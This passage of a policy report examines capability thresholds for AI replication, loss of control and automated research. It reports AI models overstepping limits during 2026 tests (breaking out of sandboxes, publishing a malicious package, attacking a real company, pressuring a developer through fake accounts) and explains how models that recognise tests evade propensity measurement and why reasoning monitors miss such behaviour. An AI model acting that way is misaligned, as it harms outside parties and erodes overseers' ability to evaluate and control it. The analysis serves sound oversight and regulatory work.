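The choice also matters because scores for a whole chain can stay low for a long time and then rise abruptly. If the invented model improved to 0.9 at every stage, its average would rise from 75 to 90 percent, while its score for the whole chain would more than double, from 30 to 66 percent. The Claude models in the Palisade experiment went from 16 to 81 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. A regulator watching only that score would have had three months between a model well below a 50 percent cut-off and one well above it. Stage scores give more warning, but they cannot show when a model has become able to replicate, so a regulator would want both.

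### The case that replication can be measured

An AI's ability to replicate itself is in some ways easier to test than its ability to help make biological weapons. The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview ended with a written protocol because participants would not have been allowed to make the virus. Testers of replication can let an agent complete the whole process on isolated machines. They can then check whether the copy answers requests on the new machine, without needing a panel of graders to decide whether one result was substantially better than another.

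The tests are also easy to repeat. The virology trial had fewer than 30 participants, whereas Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments and published their software, so other researchers can repeat them. The number of runs for each model is still modest. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so by the usual statistical formula its true success rate is probably between about 65 and 90 percent. The range for Claude Opus 4 is about 2 to 18 percent, so the later model is clearly better at this task, a more definite result than the virology trial gave.

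A replication test can also help rule out the danger. If a model always fails at an essential stage, it cannot complete the chain, however well it does at the others. But it is hard to know which stages are essential. For example, an agent that takes over other people's computers does not need money to rent servers. An open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, and in a minority of Palisade's successful runs the agent downloaded them from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. In the invented example, publishing the weights makes success at the second stage certain and raises the probability of completing the chain from 30 to 38 percent, although the model is no more capable.

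The evidence is weakest on persistence. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) graded models separately on making copies and on keeping them running, and found significant obstacles to lasting replication. The whole-chain tests of 2026 mostly do not measure persistence. A copy that has answered a request has existed for a few minutes, whereas the hazard is a population of copies that survives for weeks while people try to remove it. Nobody can fully test that on an isolated network, because the efforts of the people removing the copies also need to be tested.

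### Whose security does the test measure?

A replication score depends on the machines that the agent attacks as well as on the agent. Palisade's servers each had a single easy flaw, and Anthropic's simulated machines were open to anyone. The same models would do worse against well-maintained systems, perhaps much worse. An unchanged model could drop below a threshold if enough companies repaired their servers.

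Plenty of real equipment, however, is as badly protected as the machines in these tests, particularly cheap devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates. The outside world is not always better defended than a laboratory, as Anthropic found in 2026 when its models entered outside systems during cyber tests.

Car-safety regulators have a similar problem, since no two real accidents are alike, and they handle it by driving every car into the same barrier at the same speed. An AI regulator could keep a standard set of target machines with stated defences, and replace them as real security changed. This would make scores comparable between AI models and give a court something definite to examine. Someone would still have to decide how well to defend the targets, and that decision would largely determine which models pass. Legislators would probably have to leave it to the agency, along with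 the choice of score.

The defences against self-exfiltration belong to the developer. An outside tester can build an imitation of the developer's network, but the results will only be as good as the imitation. Testing the model inside the real network would be more informative, but it requires the developer to cooperate and accept some risk. A high success rate there might reflect poor security as much as a dangerous model, and the developer could fix the security without changing the model.

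### Whether copying is a harm

The strongest reason to doubt that replication should be a threshold is that copying software does no damage in itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one of its tests, the agent must keep an AI service running as demand changes. A competent administrator would start more copies when demand rises, and cloud software does this automatically. A threshold based only on that definition would therefore cover a good deal of routine maintenance.

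The looser definition is easy to measure but catches too much. OpenAI avoids this by including severe harm in its definition, which then describes something worth preventing. But a test for that definition would have to show an agent surviving, growing and committing serious crimes, which is far more than any existing test attempts. A regulator might not be able to show that a model meets the definition until a model has already done these things.

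*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that it is far from clear that an agent escapes when its model's weights leave the developer's systems. The entity with coherent goals may consist of the weights together with a memory and a set of subordinate agents, and a copy might not act to help the original succeed. This matters more for deciding whom to hold liable than for prevention, because stolen weights are dangerous even if they have no goals. Any criminal who found the files could run the model without the developer's filters.

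The better argument for listing replication is that it takes away the remedy for other harms. A developer can switch off a misbehaving model that runs only in its own data centre. Once working copies exist elsewhere, as Air and colleagues point out, somebody has to disable every one. Replication looks weak on severity, one of OpenAI's five criteria, because the copies still have to do something terrible. It looks strong on irremediability, another of the five, although that criterion concerns harms that people cannot repair, and replication only makes other harms harder to stop.

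Self-spreading programs, known as worms, have been around for decades, and most were eventually brought under control. According to Zhou and Freeman, AI adds the ability to work out unfamiliar devices on its own. One model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a system to spread slowly, doubling only every few days, which would give defenders some time. An ordinary worm that relies on a single flaw stops spreading when people repair that flaw, whereas an AI system might find another.

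If small open-weight models are the most likely to replicate autonomously, a mandate could list the hazard and still not cover those models. Anthropic's proposal for legislation covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on more than 55 trillion tokens to reach the limit, and a smaller model would need even more. The limit makes sense for weapons and automated research, where the largest models are the most capable. But small models have an advantage in replication because they can run on a few television boxes.

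## Why loss of control cannot be read off capability alone

Replication tests show whether a model can copy itself when a tester tells it to. They do not show whether it would do so unprompted, or whether its ordinary work would give it the chance. Loss of control depends on all three factors: capability (what a model can do), propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance), and access (the tools, permissions and connections it has where people use it). Similarly, many bank employees know how to steal, but few would, and those few can do little damage if nobody can open the vault alone.

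Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds:

probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds

Propensity mostly determines the first term, which Anthropic estimated from evidence about the model's training and behaviour. Capability and access together determine the second, which Anthropic estimated from evidence about its own monitoring and security.

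A weapons threshold can largely ignore how likely an attempt at harm is. When millions of people use a model, it is safe to assume that some of them will try to misuse it, so a capability test covers most of what a regulator needs to know. In a loss of control, the attempt has to come from the model itself, and assuming it will happen could be badly wrong. A regulator that did so anyway would have to assume that every capable model will attempt sabotage.

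### How Anthropic and Google write the threshold

Anthropic's policy calls its sabotage category "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system acts in ways its developer did not intend. If a developer's systems reach the threshold, Anthropic wants the developer to make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out sabotage, using some combination of the evidence in the last column.

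| Factor | What puts a system over the threshold | Evidence that can support the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A moderate ability to pursue goals alone and to deceive | Tests showing that the model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices |
| Propensity | Nothing, since it is enough that the system could do the damage if something directed it to | Signs that the model lacks a tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage |
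| Access | Heavy reliance on the system, and extensive access to sensitive assets | Restrictions, code review and monitoring that leave few chances for sabotage |

A company can cross this threshold without building anything new if it gives an existing model more work and access to more systems. The same model might exceed the threshold at a developer that lets it help train its successor, but not at a firm that uses it to draft letters. A regulator that tested the model in a laboratory would see no difference, so the regulator would have to inspect how each company uses the model.

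The harm is also hard to prove in court. The row covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. Anthropic's April update gives a proportional rise of 50 percent or more as an example of a very large increase. A rise from 2 to 3 percent would qualify, but nobody can estimate such odds well enough to tell 2 percent from 3.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised on April 17, uses capability alone for its threshold, but propensity and access can determine the outcome of the risk assessments that follow. A model reaches the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level when it is so good at working out the details of its setting and getting round basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. Google then carries out periodic risk assessments, which may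 consider the model's propensities and the defences around it, and must cover high-risk uses inside the company. Google can accept the model without new safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

The previous version, of September 2025, had two levels for what Google called instrumental reasoning, and described them as "illustrative only". The 2026 framework keeps the first almost word for word and drops the second, which covered models that might undermine human control even while Google was monitoring their output. Google's only response to that second level was further research. Google now treats the remaining level as a sign of "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and reserves the severe levels in this area for models that speed up or automate AI research.

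Both companies use a capability threshold to decide when to examine a model more closely, not whether it is safe. Legislators who copied only the threshold would leave out the part of each policy that deals with propensity.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models entered real organisations' systems in 2026 while developers or their partners were testing the models' hacking ability. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a test agent had broken out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face's live systems. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that this had more to do with failed containment than with a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security practice still determines how such cases turn out.

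After that disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. On July 30 it reported three incidents, and in August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four cases, the model's task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

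The models did different things with it:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
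- An internal research model broke into unrelated outside accounts, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

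In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was part of a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have taken those statements as proof of what the models believed. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment as well as the faulty set-up: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

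The evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same computer output that the original had seen, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went outside its test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of replays. When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for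 a simulated one instead.

Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. It also found no sign that any of the models had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. The models were trying to finish an exercise, not to escape, and did not take enough care over whose computers they used.

### What a capability threshold would have caught

A threshold for hacking ability would presumably have covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic had already held back Mythos Preview because of that ability. But crossing such a threshold usually leads to filters on the released product, and Anthropic had deliberately switched those filters off for the tests. Its filters for Claude Fable 5, which it did release, would have blocked the three incidents that it studied in depth.

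So the incidents happened during the tests that capability thresholds depend on. A legislature that required more of these tests without rules for isolating them might cause more such incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

A high threshold would also have missed some of the models. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems three months before Anthropic held back any model for its hacking skill, and the Hugging Face break-in came before OpenAI had flagged any model as possibly Critical.

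Capability also does not predict behaviour well. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulated tests and ran several models through them. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A regulator with only a capability score would have had no reason to expect the newer models to behave better.

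The OpenAI case counts in favour of capability thresholds. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and the AI Security Institute granted it on purpose, but OpenAI's agent broke out of its enclosure. Hacking skill can give a model access that nobody meant it to have. The three factors are therefore not independent, and a limit on access becomes less reliable as the model improves.

### When a model recognises a test

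Capability thresholds don't measure propensity, so a mandate could require testing it directly and limit how often a model misbehaves in a standard set of situations. The results would depend heavily on details of the set-up. When Anthropic replayed the incident and reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40 percent of the time if it came three steps earlier. Under a rule that a model must stop in at least 80 percent of cases, Mythos 5 would pass with the later reminder and fail with the earlier one.

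A bigger difficulty is that the model may realise it is being tested. A breath test works even on a driver who knows about it, because nobody can lower their blood alcohol by behaving well for a minute. A propensity test, however, relies on the model behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. Suppose also that it recognises 90 percent of tests. These figures are invented. Testers will then see misbehaviour in

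0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01

or 1 percent of tests, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests does not help, because it only makes the testers more confident of the wrong figure. If the next model recognises 99 percent of tests, they will see a rate of 0.1 percent and report a tenfold improvement, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's results fit either explanation. In its rebuilt scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Perhaps they would have held back on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings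 were simulated, and it was mistaken.

Mythos 5 behaved badly in the real world while writing that it was in a test. Researchers mostly fear the opposite, a model that behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. In 72 percent of Mythos 5's actions, its written reasoning treated what it saw as part of the simulation. Training a model on thousands of artificial exercises may teach it to treat everything as an exercise, although Anthropic did not establish that this was the cause.

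The model's answers also changed with the audience. When Anthropic paused the run and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when it was also assured that the operators would not read the answer. The effect is modest, but it should worry anyone who relies on asking a model about itself.

Nobody has a reliable general figure for how often current models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its argument that models may do so more often than the company believes. Testers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model does not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, argued in May that evaluators therefore need "white-box" access, meaning access to a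 model's internal workings as well as its output. Anthropic had that access to Mythos 5, and its tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

Regulators have met this problem before. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring the exhaust on the road. Similarly, monitoring AI models in use provides better evidence than testing them, but only after people have begun to rely on them.

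Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But a second set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Google's discarded second level described a similar situation.

### Whether low capability can still rule the risk out

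A defender of capability thresholds can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that if either term in the formula is close to zero, so is the probability of harm. A model that cannot carry out serious sabotage is safe whatever its propensities, and testers know far more about measuring capability than about measuring propensity. Anthropic's policy allows a developer's argument to be fairly simple, and to rely heavily on what its models cannot do, when the risk first becomes plausible.

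Limited access is no longer enough to rule out loss of control at the leading developers. Anthropic's April update considered six routes to disaster, including self-exfiltration and poisoning the training data of later models. Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, so the company could not rule out any of the six on the basis of limited access alone.

METR has twice reached conclusions that support the defender. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), the report found that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without its permission, but not to make one highly robust. Means, motive and opportunity correspond to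 capability, propensity and access. All three were present to some degree, and the danger stayed small because the agents were not capable enough to keep a rogue deployment going.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal if the risk were higher. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

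METR judged that a capability argument ruled out catastrophe when the evidence about propensity could not. This result supports the use of capability thresholds, and legislators should keep them. A threshold set low enough could exempt the great majority of models from any further inquiry.

But the argument holds only while the models stay weak. Unlike safeguards, which can improve as models do, a limit on capability disappears with progress. If METR is right about what is keeping the risk low, the next large improvement could remove most of the protection at once, and Anthropic's evidence about propensity would not be ready to replace it.

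The risk also depends on monitoring, because a model's lack of stealth protects people only if someone is watching. Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are not good at doing harm unnoticed. Yet the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January without hiding anything, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The damage was far short of a catastrophe, so the case does not refute METR's conclusion.

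Anthropic's risk ratings changed for reasons that a capability score would not have shown. In February it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and in April it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. It rated the alignment risk "very low" in the main text of the document accompanying Mythos 5 but "low" in the summary, which it corrected to "very low" on June 25 (Anthropic, 2026). In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

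Anthropic said it gave the higher rating because of what its models had done, although capability had also risen. By then it had a stronger, unreleased model that it calls Model 2. The company added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", which suggests that the distinction between the two ratings is fine. If a statute had attached a duty to the higher rating, the summary's slip in June could have triggered that duty by accident.

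### Degrees of loss of control

Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. The models acted outside their developers' control for up to 34 hours at a time, so under a loose definition several companies lost control. A strict definition would exclude these incidents, because a developer that had noticed could have stopped the run.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, tries to make the term "loss of control" usable by dividing it into three degrees. It plots 12 scenarios from earlier literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for severity, and then distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Apollo Research wants governments to be able to start preparing now, which is difficult while the same term covers both an agent that deletes the wrong files and a permanent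 loss of human power.

The incidents of 2026 did limited damage and ended within days, so they probably belong at the deviation end of the scale. A legislature could set duties according to the degree of loss of control. For example, a deviation might require only a report to the regulator, while anything more persistent might justify an order to shut systems down.

The scales are rough, however. They run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, and economic impact is a poor measure of some of the worst cases. For example, a model that corrupted the training of its successor might cause no economic loss for a year. Persistence is also hard to judge at the time. The January intrusion lasted hours if we count until the model stopped, but seven months if we count until the developer found out.

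The degrees also describe events, whereas a capability threshold describes a model before anything has happened. A regulator can use them to judge how serious an escape is, but not to predict which model is likely to escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to that by proposing five warning levels based on signs of trouble. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or live use. The behaviours that concern the institute include changing conduct during evaluations and copying weights to outside servers. A regulator could act on such signs before a disaster, but the level would depend on how hard each developer looked. Anthropic, for example, had no break-ins on record until it searched its old transcripts.

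## How developers have defined automated AI research as a threshold

A developer has a strong reason to notice when its models speed up its research, because it is paying for the speed, whereas it may not find out for months that it has lost control of a model. Google makes use of this and may judge its models partly by its own rate of progress, because it does not expect any outsider to work much harder than it does at automating AI research. By contrast, when it tests for weapons-related abilities, it has to allow for outsiders who work much harder than its own staff to draw them out. Developers still have to decide how much automation is too much, and Anthropic has changed its threshold four times in 21 months.

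### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

Developers mostly define automated AI research by whether a model can do researchers' jobs (a replacement definition) or by how fast AI improves, regardless of who does the work (a pace definition). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use both. OpenAI's High level covers a model that helps researchers without replacing them.

| Developer | Kind | Threshold |
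|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic | Pace | It observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, High | Help | The model is worth as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 |
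| OpenAI, Critical | Replacement | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Pace | The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months |
| Google, acceleration | Pace | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google, automation | Replacement | The model can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI, at about the same total cost |

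OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Small differences in these definitions could determine whether a model meets a threshold. A model that did all of a company's research at four times the cost of human staff would meet Anthropic's replacement definition but probably not Google's. Google's "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, which would require a far more capable model. Google also gives no number for "substantially". Anthropic's threshold also covers research in other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

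AI could replace researchers before it speeds up research, or the other way around. Suppose a model instantly does 95 percent of the work on every project. It has not replaced the researchers, but each of them could now finish 20 times as many projects if nothing else held them back. A company that swapped each researcher for one equally good agent would have replaced its staff without speeding up research, at least until it added more agents. This is a good reason to use both definitions and count the threshold as crossed when either is met.

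Developers differ even more in how they plan to respond to the threshold than in how they define it. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for the same halt to development as in cybersecurity. Google recommends tighter security for the weights. It also wants the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases the model or uses it for high-risk internal work, including automating AI research. It does not require this before developing the model further. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's commitment to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, one of which is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

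Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer past this threshold should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including its own chief executive and users backed by the most capable states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own. But if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development until it can make such an argument. The same discovery could therefore stop work at one company but not at another.

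### Anthropic's first three versions

Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 because it feared that AI-driven research could produce rapid, unpredictable advances and outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. A model would cross the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by causing "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling.

Effective scaling treats better methods as extra computing power, so an algorithm that gets the same results with a third of the arithmetic counts as a threefold gain. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling grew about 35-fold per year on average between early 2018 and early 2024, multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements added after the main training. Dramatic acceleration meant two such years of progress in one, or 35² ≈ 1,200, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000.

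The cut-off of 1,000 depended on an informal estimate of 3. An estimate of 2 would have given a cut-off of about 550, and an estimate of 4 about 2,200. A statute that copied the 1,000 would have contained a definite number based on a fairly rough estimate.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The first, AI R&D-4, was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. The second, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration of AI development. It required at least ASL-4 security, which is intended to stop states from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

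The lower level became hard to rule out within a year. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower level in its rewritten policy and kept only the test of two years' progress in one. Most of the protection remained, because the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new sabotage category called for a similar argument about misaligned models. But the policy no longer had an early warning level for automated research itself. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties, but it has not yet done so.

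### Twice the productivity or twice the pace

The February wording lasted just over five weeks. Readers pointed out that "compress two years" of progress into one could mean that a model doubles the rate at which AI improves or, on a looser reading, that it doubles researchers' productivity. On April 2, Anthropic said it meant the rate at which AI improves.

The April policy illustrates this with a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the pace means fitting two of those years into one:

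9 × 9 = 81

An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress, so a regulator who made the easy mistake of doubling the 9 would act much too early by Anthropic's standard.

In this example, research would have to go three times as fast to double the overall pace, because AI researchers do not directly speed up the building of chips and data centres. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

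More researchers do not speed up research in proportion, because they share the same computers and sometimes duplicate each other's work. Suppose the pace of progress varies with research labour to the power 0.4 while computing power is fixed. Four times the labour then gives

4^0.4 ≈ 1.74

or about 1.7 times the progress. Doubling the pace would take 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 times the labour. The exponent is only an assumption, and it matters a great deal:

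| Exponent | Pace with four times the labour | Labour needed for twice the pace | Labour needed for five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 32 times | 3,125 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 5.7 times | 56 times |
| 0.6 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 15 times |

Nobody knows how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so abundant extra labour would not produce an enormous speed-up.

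*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour can substitute for computing power. In one of its two models it can, so a company short of chips could compensate with more labour. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, the two are complements. Extra researchers would then mostly wait for machines, and beyond some point adding more would hardly raise the pace of research. Because these results conflict, a regulator could not calculate the pace from the amount of labour and would have to measure it directly.

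Faster coding is a further step away from faster progress, because researchers do other things besides write code. METR (2026) published a formula for this in July:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is how many times more productive a researcher becomes, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. METR does not know σ for AI research, so it tries a range of values.

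Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The researcher becomes 2.3 times as productive if extra code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), or 5.5 times as productive if it is a good substitute (σ = 2). If we treat these gains as extra labour and apply the exponent of 0.4, the pace of progress rises to between 1.4 and just under 2 times what it was. On these assumptions, a company could make its programmers ten times as fast and still fall short of Anthropic's pace threshold.

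Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, which may well be true of what the company had always meant. But a regulator enforcing the February text could have chosen either the April meaning or a looser one. Under the looser reading, a model would have crossed the threshold by doubling productivity, whereas the April text required something closer to a sixfold increase if the exponent is 0.4.

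### A doubling that does not show

The April version also changed the baseline from the average pace of 2018–2024 to the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The new baseline isolates the effect of automation better, but nobody can observe it. Anthropic would have to estimate how fast its staff would have worked without tools they now use every day.

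It also led to an odd result. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress while other things halve it, perhaps because chips are scarce or the easy discoveries are gone. If the ordinary pace is 1, then

1 × 2 × ½ = 1

and AI improves exactly as fast as before. Without AI's help, the pace would have been ½. Under the April wording, progress is running at twice the expected rate, so the main condition is met although nothing has visibly sped up.

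In July, Anthropic ruled this case out. Progress now has to be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate that the company has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that fastest rate was 1 and the pace without AI would have fallen to 0.5, AI would have to quadruple the pace to 2. The company also now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

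Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI ever faster. It explained that if the overall pace of progress stays constant, there may be a strong argument that it will remain so, with the slowdown from other causes continuing to offset the gains from AI. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

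The July version fits the purpose of giving society time to prepare, since that time depends on how fast AI actually improves. It is also somewhat easier to check, because historical rates of progress are on record. But the policy does not specify a unit for overall AI capabilities. It mentions effective scale only as an example, and the pace could have doubled by one measure of progress but not by another.

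The slowdown might also be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it, the pace could double within months of new factories opening, and the AI systems doing the research would already be in place. Anthropic's definition includes both expected and observed acceleration, so the company could act in advance, but only if it correctly predicted the end of the shortage.

A developer can also remain below the pace threshold when people do little of the research. With an exponent of 0.4, AI can double the pace only by raising total research labour to 5.7 times what the human staff provide, at which point AI does about 82 percent of it. Just below that point, the developer would already depend heavily on work that its staff could not fully check. Anthropic's policy covers that danger in a separate sabotage category, so a legislature that copied only the entry for automated research would leave the danger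 out.

### OpenAI's late trigger

OpenAI has kept its definition since April 2025 despite criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that the Critical level comes too late and leaves its main terms undefined. The post rejects the superhuman research scientist as a criterion because it would be too late to act once such an agent existed. The other criterion, a fivefold pace of progress, has to last "several months". If that means six months, the post estimates that AI would make roughly three years of progress before the threshold applied.

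The arithmetic is slightly off. Six months at five times the ordinary pace is two and a half years of progress, which is two years more than would have happened anyway. Reaching three years of total progress would take a little over seven months.

However, the post assumes for simplicity that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold. If the pace first climbed steadily over six months, it would average three times normal during the climb and add a year and a half of progress, for a total of four years. If "several months" means three and the jump is sudden, the total is only 15 months. So the criticism still holds after the correction, and how late the threshold is depends heavily on the undefined word "several". In OpenAI's own example, a generation of improvement takes four weeks at the fivefold pace, so in six months it could go through six generations of models.

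A "generational" improvement is not well defined either. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3. It previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. The step took 14 weeks counting to the announcement or 31 counting to the release, so a fifth of it is about three to six weeks. OpenAI also chooses when to release a model and what to call it. The post is right that the threshold would be hard to falsify as written.

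The post also objects that OpenAI evaluates itself. In the document that accompanied GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators, although several outside bodies had tested the model's biological and hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. A law that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for this clause. Anthropic, which also makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do, thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

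Some of the post's own evidence supports a respectable case for a late trigger, though. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 percent range), so the fastest plausible rate is 3.2 times the slowest. A doubling of the pace could go undetected within that uncertainty, but a fivefold rise would be hard to miss. The post uses the estimate against OpenAI's threshold, but the estimate is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold, which the post cites as a stricter alternative. The post adds that many recent gains come from methods used after the main training, where measurements are even less precise, so even a fivefold rise might be hard to detect.

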